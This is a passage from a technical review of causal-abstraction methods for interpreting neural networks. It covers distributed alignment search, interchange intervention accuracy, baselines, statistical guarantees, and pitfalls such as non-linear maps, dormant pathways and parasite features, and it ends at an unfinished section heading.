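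On 1,000 questions that Alpaca gets wrong, the best IIA for the causal model with both checks fell to 0.71, though the pattern of locations remained similar. The researchers suggest that Alpaca goes through the same steps on these questions and narrowly misses the right answer. If so, the explanation also applies beyond the original test questions, but less reliably.

### Comparing ways of choosing the coordinates

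A rotation is one of several possible alignment maps. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares five methods. DAS learns new directions. A second method keeps the original neurons and learns a mask that selects which ones to swap. Two others learn the same kind of mask, one over principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and the other over the features of sparse autoencoders. The fifth swaps the whole state.

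The benchmark has two multiple-choice tasks, one about the colours of objects, which the prompt states, and one made up of school science questions. In both, the causal model first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves the letter printed there. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base and second in the source, and the two questions use different letters. The language model should output the base question's second letter if a swap transfers the position, but the letter of the source's correct option if it transfers the answer.

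A further task tests what a model knows about cities. The researchers swap a feature that should encode one attribute of a city, such as the continent Paris is in. Half of the questions ask about a different attribute, which must not change. Swapping the whole state changes every attribute, so it does badly on this task. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

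| Variable and language model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions, Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position, colour questions, Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position, colour questions, Qwen | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| Position, science questions, Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
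| Position, science questions, Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Continent of a city, Llama | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city, Gemma | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Country of a city, Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
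| Language of a city, Gemma | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Language of a city, Llama | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. It beats plain neurons by 4 to 18 points, which supports the view that variables generally don't line up with neurons. Features from sparse autoencoders, which were meant to improve on neurons, did worse than neurons on average. For the retrieved answer letter, swapping the whole state at the best layer succeeded 99 to 100 percent of the time, because the state there contains little except the answer. A near-perfect score is therefore not impressive when the variable equals the output.

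DAS also had an advantage, because it is the only method here that uses the observer's model to build its features. The masks use that model only to choose among existing features. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a target for methods that find features without supervision. The scores cover only inputs that the language models answer correctly. No method did well on every variable. Country and language stayed at or below 70 percent even at the best layer, and the carry in two-digit addition was harder still.

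### Adding months in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* uses DAS to choose between two explanations of how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space. The model might therefore start at August and move six steps around the circle. Or it might convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and turn 14 into February.

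The researchers first used DAS to find the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. To test the starting month, they took its value from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April", which should produce December. At the final token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swaps of either input worked more than 95 percent of the time. Just after it, the score for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while swaps of the result began to work nearly every time. Weekdays, hours of the day and plain addition gave similar results, although the researchers trained each search separately. Llama therefore seems to combine the two inputs in this one feed-forward part.

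This locates the calculation but does not show whether Llama adds or moves round a circle. To test this, the researchers swapped states between different tasks. If Llama computes 14 before answering that six months after August is February, then inserting the state from "6+8=" into another question about months should make it answer February. These swaps succeeded at least 40 percent of the time in all three cyclic tasks, and for months they succeeded about as often as Llama normally answers correctly. Inserting the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14, and these reverse swaps never produced a month. Over 60 percent of them gave the expected sum if answers such as 114 are counted as 14, an error the researchers attribute to the model not storing the hundreds digit.

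The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, but states from questions with those sums produced different numbers in the addition problem. A position on a circle of 12 months could not have distinguished them. The circle for the resulting month also became readable at the final token only in layers 22 to 25, after the calculation. The addition hypothesis also accounts for some of Llama's errors. Llama gets every month question right when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55 percent right when the answer falls in a new year. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63 percent of cases, so Llama often fails when converting the sum to a month.

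The researchers then looked for neurons whose output falls largely within the subspace that DAS found for the sum. Only 28 did so clearly, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that part of the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the others to zero left it at 86 percent. Each of the 28 responds at regular intervals as the sum rises, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 2 separates odd sums from even ones, and the neurons with period 10 together indicate the last digit. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 12 months or 7 days. The study covers one language model and only questions that count forwards, and it does not establish how Llama turns 14 into February.

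### The assumption that variables are linear

All of these searches assume that a variable lies in a linear subspace, meaning that some fixed set of directions carries the variable and nothing else that matters. The variable's values can still form a curve within that subspace. For example, two directions span a plane, which can contain a circle, so DAS can find the periodic codes for sums in Llama. Joshua Engels and colleagues have shown that language models contain circular features that do not break down into separate one-dimensional features.

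The way a network encodes symbols can also violate the assumption. Geiger and colleagues' paper on computational explanation describes small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a vector stores which symbol it is, and its size stores the symbol's place in the sequence. Suppose a symbol in first place has size 100, in second place 10 and in third place 1. The sequence "a, b, a" then has a value of 101 in the direction for "a" and 10 in the direction for "b". To change only the third symbol, a researcher would have to remove 1 from the 101 and leave the 100. Swapping the whole coordinate would change the first symbol too, and no rotation separates the first symbol from the third.

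It is unclear how common non-linear codes are in large language models. Linear methods have found variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar, factual recall and much else, but most of this work assumed linearity and could not have found non-linear codes. A network trained on the board game Othello seemed at first to represent the board non-linearly, but later work recovered the board with linear methods. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for non-linear codes in neural networks as growing.

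Better scores from non-linear methods don't prove that a model encodes a variable non-linearly. In the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, two non-linear extensions of DAS outperformed the original on facts about cities in Llama, with averages of about 84 against 75 for continents and 70 against 58 for countries. But the more complex extension used its non-linear part only during training, so its gain may come from an easier search rather than from non-linear encoding in Llama. The organisers also warn that a flexible map may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the model.

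A low DAS score is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that no rotation can isolate. More flexible maps would reduce this risk, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that any network can be matched to any algorithm if arbitrary invertible maps are allowed, so the observer has to restrict which maps to use.

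## Measuring where the explanation holds and where it fails

Researchers usually report the result of an alignment search as a single IIA, averaged over all the pairs they tried. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a score of 70 percent means that the observer's model is mostly right or that it is misleading about what the network does. To tell which, researchers need to know which swaps failed.

### What one average can hide

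Suppose half of the car park's test images were taken by day and half by night, and the observer's model scores 0.85 overall. Three quite different patterns give that average:

| Base and source images | Share of pairs | Slightly wrong everywhere | Wrong at night | Wrong when day and night mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both by day | 1/4 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One by day, one by night | 1/2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
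| Both by night | 1/4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All pairs | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the causal model is slightly wrong on all kinds of images, the observer can learn little from its failures. If it is wrong only on night images, the observer can rely on it for day images and investigate only the night ones. If it fails only when a test combines day and night images, the network may represent "car present" differently in the two.

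A circuit with a high score can also combine two separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied circuits, which are small sets of connections that preserve a model's behaviour on a task when everything else is disabled. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, they mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in a Llama model that handled both. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task separately. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit combined parts of both, and only 28 percent of its connections belonged to both of the separate circuits.

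The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive versions of the same sentences. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In another 86, only one of the two circuits worked on both variants, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other. They recommend grouping inputs by which connections matter for each input before looking for circuits.

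### Sorting inputs by how they swap

*Bucketing the Good Apples* groups inputs by the results of swaps instead. The method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the explanation.
2. Find a candidate match for a variable, for example with DAS. The method is most useful when the IIA is well above chance but not close to 1.
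3. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer. Then look for a large group in which at least 98 percent of pairs are linked, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining inputs.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either labels that people have chosen or features from inside the network.

The 98 percent threshold is more forgiving than the rule used on BERT in 2021, when a single failed swap broke up a group.

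The first test used a small GPT-2 model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where each input determines whether A, B and C are true. The researchers deliberately began with a causal model that had only one variable, the final answer. At one location in the GPT-2 model, DAS matched this variable with an IIA of about 0.78. Sorting the inputs produced one group in which "A and B" was always false, so the answer was just C, and another in which "A and B" was always true.

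This suggests that the location holds C rather than the answer. To check this, suppose A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time. If the location held exactly C, the output after a swap would differ from the causal model's prediction when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". That happens in 3/16 of pairs, so the expected IIA is 13/16, or about 0.81, which is close to the observed score.

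The researchers then added "A and B" to the causal model as a variable and found a near-perfect match for it at one location and a partial match at an earlier one. When they sorted the inputs by swaps at the earlier location, A was false for every input in one group, so they split the variable into A and B. The final model computes "A and B" first and then combines the result with C. This order distinguishes it from "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer for every input. But the researchers already knew the formula and could label every input with A, B and C. On an unfamiliar task, someone would have to think of those labels before they could recognise what the groups had in common.

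The second test returned to how language models look up linked items. A Gemma model read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the sentence's position in the list. Only 24 percent of pairs swapped successfully in both directions. The well-explained group was mainly questions about the first three sentences and the last one, and the badly explained group was mainly questions about the sentences in between.

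Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by plotting the results by position, and the badly explained cases helped them improve the hypothesis. In the middle of the list, the language model's unexplained answers tended to come from sentences close to the predicted one, so the position signal there was blurred rather than absent. Their combined causal model needs the direct pointer as well as the name, because the state at each word in these language models can only draw on that word and earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" can't include information about the later word "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name whose state contains "tea".

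In the Gemma experiment, a classifier using only the position of the sentence selected inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90 percent. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached 98 percent, so the network's internal state is a better predictor than position of where the hypothesis holds. A classifier can also raise its IIA by selecting fewer inputs, so reports should give the share of inputs selected along with the score.

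A high score within a group can also be uninformative. The third test was for the language spoken in a city, using a version of DAS that also tries to leave the city's other attributes unchanged. The IIA on new cities was only 14.3 percent, but sorting produced groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with scores of about 98 percent. The paper concludes that the subspace separates a few major languages. The scores don't establish even that, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect would also score well. The formula inputs for which "A and B" is true have the same problem, since their answer is always "true". The position groups are better evidence, because a swap between a question about the first sentence and one about the last should change the answer. Scoring each group only on impactful pairs would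 avoid the problem.

### Combining several causal models

If different inputs fit different causal models, an observer can combine the models into one that checks which group an input belongs to and then applies that group's rules. Pîslar and colleagues give the example of a network that sums three numbers, X, Y and Z. It adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and otherwise adds all three at once.

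In their experiments, the researchers formed the groups from the results of swaps. For each candidate model, they ranked the inputs by how often their swaps succeeded and added inputs to a group for as long as the group's average IIA stayed above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest group to its candidate model, then repeated the procedure with the remaining inputs. They assigned any inputs left over to the trivial model.

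The threshold sets the trade-off between faithfulness and the share of inputs explained. In the logic task, which has 64 possible inputs, every candidate covered all of them at a threshold of 0.8, so combining models could not increase coverage. The 75 and 88 percent coverage reported earlier was at a threshold of 1, with no errors allowed. In the arithmetic task, combining models also helped most at thresholds of 0.9 and above.

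The combination that explains 75 percent of the inputs does no better than states with no effect would. Each of its variables has two values, and each value occurs in half of the inputs. Swaps between inputs with the same value should change nothing, so a state with no effect would appear to explain half of the inputs without error. A second variable would cover half of the remainder in the same way. Only the 88 percent combination beats this baseline. The states do seem to have some effect, because a state with no effect would average 0.75 over all 64 inputs, and the single models reached at least 0.8.

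The procedure scores only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model. A combination of models could therefore score perfectly even when swaps between inputs assigned to different models fail, as in the last column of the car-park table.

### How many interventions a claim needs

Every IIA is an estimate from a limited number of swaps. Asiaee proposes stating exactly what it estimates:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

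X is an input drawn from a stated set, I is an intervention drawn by a stated rule, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For IIA, Y is 1 if the swap gives the predicted answer and 0 if it doesn't. θ is the average of Y over an unlimited number of draws of X and I.

θ depends on the rule for drawing interventions. Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with simplified versions of it. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each of these units had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the version agreed with the original after 99.0 percent of interventions. At a 50 percent chance, agreement fell to 68.9 percent. Each figure holds only for its own swap rate, so anyone who reports one should also say how they chose the swaps.

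If researchers fix the number of swaps n in advance, they can be sure of coming within ε of θ, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

At 95 percent confidence, an estimate within 5 percentage points needs 738 swaps, within 2 points 4,612, and within 1 point 18,445. These counts assume independent draws. A researcher can make 9,900 ordered pairs from 100 inputs, but because the pairs share inputs, they carry much less information than 9,900 independent draws.

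The guarantee also fails if researchers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. A 95 percent interval has up to a 5 percent chance of missing the true value at any single check. Someone who checks after 100, 200 and 300 swaps has several chances to stop when the score is high by luck.

Asiaee's solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each look at the data, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest kind divides the permitted 5 percent error among all possible stopping points, which makes the intervals wide. A more efficient kind works like a series of bets against each candidate value of θ. If the candidate is correct, the bettor has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the researcher can reject any candidate once the bets against it have reached that amount.

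For the simplified network that agreed 99.0 percent of the time, the betting method needed 64 samples to certify a score of at least 0.90, and the simpler method needed 1,141. For another version, with an estimated score of 0.984, the betting method needed 342 samples to certify a score of at least 0.95, and the simpler method needed 9,849. Scores close to the threshold required far more samples. For a version that scored about 0.917, the betting method needed 4,725 samples to certify 0.90, and the simpler method hadn't certified it after 10,000. In 500 test runs where the experimenter looked at the results after every ten samples, the 95 percent betting intervals contained the true value 96.6 percent of the time.

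Researchers who find a failure often want to test more inputs like it, which would lower the average. They can correct for this by weighting each result by its probability under the original sampling rule divided by its probability under the new one. Searching many locations for the best match tends to inflate the winning score, because that score is probably high partly by chance. For a search over 100 locations, the simplest correction is to divide δ by 100. By the formula above, this raises the number of swaps needed for a 5-point margin from 738 to 1,659 per location.

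These methods make the score reliable, but as Asiaee points out, they can't show that the score measures the right thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends also repeating the whole search on resampled data and with different kinds of intervention, to see whether the explanation itself changes.

### Which scores to compare it with

An IIA means little unless we know what a wrong explanation would score. The easiest baseline is chance, which is the IIA from swapping a state that has no effect or from using a randomly chosen alignment. This baseline can be high and can differ between hypotheses, as it did for Alpaca's price task.

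The second comparison uses new inputs, because a search can fit quirks of the examples it learned from. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, divides its examples into 70 percent for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for testing, and forms pairs only within each part. Dividing the pairs instead would let the same input appear in both training and testing. Keeping test inputs separate is even more important after sorting, because researchers chose the inputs in a well-explained group for their successful swaps.

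Reporting scores on both old and new inputs also helps to explain a failure. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit problems. In one version of the model, swaps succeeded 3.1 percent of the time on the problems used to choose the alignment and 1.6 percent on new ones. In another version, they succeeded 9.4 and 12.5 percent of the time. The search barely found a match even on the old problems, so poor generalisation does not explain the failure.

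The third comparison is with an untrained network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the researchers tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks have similar problems, and lists causal abstraction among the methods that can produce explanations of random networks.

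Correcting for the number of tests isn't always enough. A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, so a probe may be able to read a property that the network never learned. The paper therefore proposes applying the whole method to several randomised copies of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

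With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this with probes on BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do detectably better on the trained network than on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did detectably better on the trained network only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, the researchers probed a language model for the locations of places and compared it with copies that kept its original word representations but had the rest randomised. Probes on the last layers of the trained model still did clearly better, so training had added something beyond what the word representations contained. These experiments tested probes rather than swaps, but researchers can run an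 alignment search on random copies in the same way.

Shuffling the labels takes less computation, but the test can be too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations, where the quantities of interest vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, so every smooth quantity passed, whether or not the network had learned it. *PhysSAE* instead applied its full procedure to five untrained networks and to networks trained on other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of those scores. If the same kind of search scored 0.80 on untrained copies of the car-park network, the search would account for most of a 0.85 score on the trained one.

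## Checking whether a good match is spurious

Untrained networks are a useful comparison because some alignment maps can find almost any variable in almost any network. A map more flexible than a rotation can combine information that the network keeps separate, so a swap may succeed because the map, rather than the network, computes the variable.

### Maps that do the calculation themselves

A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows how this can happen. In the same-or-different task, suppose a system stores two values: D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the finished answer. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect. Now re-describe the two values as

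B₁ = D₁, B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise

The new variable B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, although the system never stored that fact separately. No information is lost, because D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ = B₂.

Suppose the first pair in the base input differs and the second pair matches. D₁ and D₂ are then both 0, so B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. Inserting B₁ = 1 from another input and converting back gives D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1. The answer changes from "no" to "yes", as a causal model with a separate variable for each pair predicts. But overwriting D₁ directly would not have changed the answer. The swap changed it because converting back also rewrote D₂, so the comparison of the two pairs took place in the map.

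*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* turns this into a general theorem. If any invertible map is allowed, an observer can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, under four further conditions:

- Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
- For each possible answer, every layer has some state that would produce it.
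- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time:

1. Give each state that a real input produces a new code, chosen so that every single coordinate identifies the input. There are always enough codes, because a coordinate can take any real value and the real numbers far outnumber the inputs.
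2. Assign one coordinate to each variable of the algorithm. Since the coordinate identifies the input, it also fixes the value the variable should have.
3. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. Together they determine the answer that the algorithm predicts.
4. No real input produces this mixture of coordinates, so the map can convert it back into any unused state. Choose one from which the network gives the predicted answer.

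The finished map is a lookup table for the results of swaps. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so the network must already solve the task when no swap is made.

Maps like this can also be learned in practice. One experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about John and Mary, which the model must complete with the right name. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100 percent in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

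If the score is far above the network's ordinary accuracy, the map may be solving the task rather than the network. Swapping an input with itself reveals this.

Another warning was that the IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training, so the map had learned something specific to the training names. Limited maps can also fail because they lack capacity. In the same-or-different network, the IIA for the causal model that stores the first object stayed near 50 percent even with a non-linear map, although the network's states seemed to contain that information.

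The dilemma in the title is that linear maps may miss variables, while unrestricted maps can confirm every hypothesis. Researchers never settled a similar debate about how complex a probe should be.

### Rocks, walls and lookup tables

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that one sequence follows the other. He later argued that by this definition a rock runs every finite program that takes no input. The rock passes through a series of physical states, and we can label the first as the program's first state, the second as its second, and so on. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules must have the program's structure. These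 are called triviality arguments because they imply that "this system runs that program" is true of nearly everything.

David Chalmers replied that the system must have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the program's state, and that these parts must affect one another as the program requires. Labels on a rock's history describe only what happened, so they give no reason to think that a different starting state would have led to the program's next step.

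Geiger and colleagues develop this reply with causal abstraction. The reply handles the rock but not the lookup table, which gives the right result for every swap between real inputs. They therefore also ask which maps an observer should be allowed to use. The choice of maps affects what a state represents as well as what the system computes, because representation depends partly on causal role. With very few limits on the maps, an observer could assign a state almost any role, and so almost any content.

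Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach these questions. This is a good answer to the theorem, because the lookup table can't predict anything about the network in advance. To extend the table to a new input, someone has to work out what the algorithm predicts and then find a state that makes the network agree. A map learned from one set of names that also worked for others would be much better evidence.

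### Dormant pathways

Restricting the search to rotations rules out lookup tables of this kind, but a rotation can still create a misleading match. In work published in 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described what they called an interpretability illusion. Suppose the car-park network has three quantities in some layer. Route and Idle are both 1 when a car is present and −1 when it isn't, while Dormant is always 0. The barrier lifts if

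Route + 2 × Dormant > 0

Route therefore does all the work. Idle has no effect, and Dormant would have an effect but never changes.

Suppose a search picks the direction halfway between Idle and Dormant. Swapping the value along this direction from a run with a car into a run without one adds 1 to both Idle and Dormant. Route is still −1 but Dormant is now 1, so the sum is 1 and the barrier lifts. The opposite swap makes Dormant −1, so the barrier stays down even though a car is in front of it. Every swap gives the predicted result, but swapping Idle alone does nothing, and neither does swapping Dormant alone, because Dormant is 0 in both runs.

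Makelov and colleagues objected that such a match relies on a direction that has no effect on later layers. Zhengxuan Wu, who had led the Alpaca study, replied with several colleagues that a genuine variable can also overlap with such directions. For example, a swap along the direction halfway between Route and Idle includes Idle but also transfers Route in full. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the objection and the reply.

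In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point to another part of the reply, that the disputed matches still let people predict and control the output. They think the dispute is about what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to raise the barrier can use the direction between Idle and Dormant. But that direction doesn't explain what normally raises the barrier, because Dormant never changes in normal use. An observer can detect this by comparing the states after a swap with the states that real inputs produce.

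### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader problem, which they call a parasite feature. One direction separates the inputs by some property and another affects the output, but the network does not use the first to set the second. An alignment map combines them, so that the effect of a swap depends on the property through the first direction and changes the output through the second. The network may ordinarily use both directions for other purposes.

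Their thought experiment starts with a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". Someone copies the model and adds a neuron that registers whether the subject of the sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy gives the same output as the original for every sentence. But consider the direction at 45 degrees between the new neuron and the direction for verb number. Replacing the copy's value along that direction for "man" with its value for "woman" can change the output from "is" to "are".

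The algebra shows why some linear maps are riskier than rotations. When an observer swaps a single coordinate, any invertible linear map changes the state to

h = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w, where r · w = 1

The vector r determines what the swap reads from the difference between source and base, and w determines what it writes into the base. The two vectors are the same in a rotation, but in other linear maps they can differ, and w can be as long as needed.

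Suppose gender is −1 or 1 along the first axis and verb number is 0 along the second. If a map reads along r = (1, 0) and writes along w = (1, 5), a swap from "man" to "woman" adds 10 to verb number. A rotation that reads and writes along the direction halfway between the axes adds only 1. Sutter and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can produce parasite features, but the conditions are stricter for rotations, which require the two groups of inputs to already lie far enough apart for the difference between them to change the output.

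In their first experiment, the researchers invented a rule that English doesn't have, in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". Their map rotated the whole state and then applied a linear map to just two coordinates. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, it had strong effects on 50 new pairs across many layers of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, where plain rotations had weaker effects. In GPT-2 Medium, however, the best plain rotation raised the odds of the target verb form about twelvefold, as much as the more flexible map did. The researchers don't settle why, but since the rule is not part of English, the result is also a reason to be cautious about ordinary DAS.

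Testing on new words does not reliably expose a parasite feature. In another experiment, the researchers trained a map that made a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, control whether Llama labeled its sentiment positive or negative. The label should instead depend on adjectives such as "impressive" or "boring". Swapping topics still made the target label 37 times as likely relative to the other label on nouns and adjectives that had not occurred in training.

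### The carry in two-digit addition

That parasite feature is easy to dismiss because gender is an implausible explanation for verb number. The next parasite feature matched a plausible hypothesis. The MIB benchmark includes a causal model of two-digit addition with a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. Replacing that carry with the 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81.

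Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99 percent of such sums right. The slightly more flexible map found it, with the best results in layer 20. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the otherwise reasonable conclusion that Llama stores the carry in a form slightly too complex for a rotation to find.

First, they searched for variables that make no sense. They kept the distinction between sums with and without a carry, but required swaps to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With 3, for example, the swap above should turn 91 into 88. Every version succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time. If the same distinction can change the answer by 3 or 7 as easily as by 10, success with 10 is very weak evidence that Llama carries digits this way.

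Second, they removed the two dimensions that the map found. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. When they removed random pairs of dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 percent, with a spread of 0.13 points. The 0.3-point drop was slightly larger than random removals usually caused, but Llama could still add almost as well without the two dimensions.

The third test examined the geometry of the two-dimensional space. At each point in the space, the researchers took a random prompt, set its two coordinates to that point, and recorded how the output changed. They then marked where ordinary prompts fall on the resulting map, which they call an intervention landscape.

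For a genuine variable, each group of prompts should lie in the region that produces its own kind of output. Ordinary subject-verb agreement fit this pattern, with singular prompts in the region for singular verbs and plural prompts in the region for plural ones. In the carry task, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but both lay in the region where the output did not change. The regions that raised or lowered the answer by 10 were separated along the other diagonal. The swaps therefore changed the answer along a different direction from the one that separated Llama's ordinary states. The invented gender rule showed the same mismatch.

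These results are strong evidence against the match the search found, but they don't show that Llama has no carry variable. It may store one elsewhere or in a non-linear form. The landscape test also works best when the separating and steering directions are clearly different. The researchers give conditions that should be sufficient to treat two directions as independent in the network, but no complete definition of independence. Comparing swapped states with ordinary ones is less useful here than for dormant pathways, because a parasite feature can move the network into a state that some other input would normally produce.

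### Several algorithms that fit equally well

A match can also be misleading because others are just as good. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons learned to return 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. They wrote down two algorithms for the task:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

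(B and not A) or (A and not B)

Two algorithms can check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1. The second checks separately for the case where only the first input is 1 and the case where only the second is. A search over all groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore didn't show which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

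Starting from the network instead of the algorithm produced even more competing explanations. The researchers found 85 circuits that could each do the task perfectly alone, and they could label each circuit's neurons as logical steps in about 536 ways on average. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

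Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though using more than four tasks made no clear further difference. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the earlier layers, and nobody has run such a count on a large language model, but these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger networks.

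Whether this matters depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics as a case where scientists tolerate several explanations, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a network's behavior may also accept several explanations. In their example, both algorithms imply that the output depends on both inputs, so that claim holds whichever algorithm the network uses. But claiming that the network computes "A or B" on the way to its answer requires further evidence that rules out the other algorithm.

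Choosing the simplest explanation is a weak way to break ties, because one extra neuron is hardly a reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues recommend using several kinds of evidence instead of one score, and stricter tests that also require the observer to justify leaving out the rest of the network.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour, then test whether a network's internal states resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. The score is near 1 if the variants and the other network are equally close, and 0 if the variants are always closer.

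Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks implemented six hand-written algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On completing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families.

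An observer could use this method to compare a trained network with networks built to run the proposed algorithm, and a low score would count against the hypothesis. But the method depends on knowing which components don't matter, and a high score between two trained networks doesn't show which algorithm they share.

### Causes hidden by a backup

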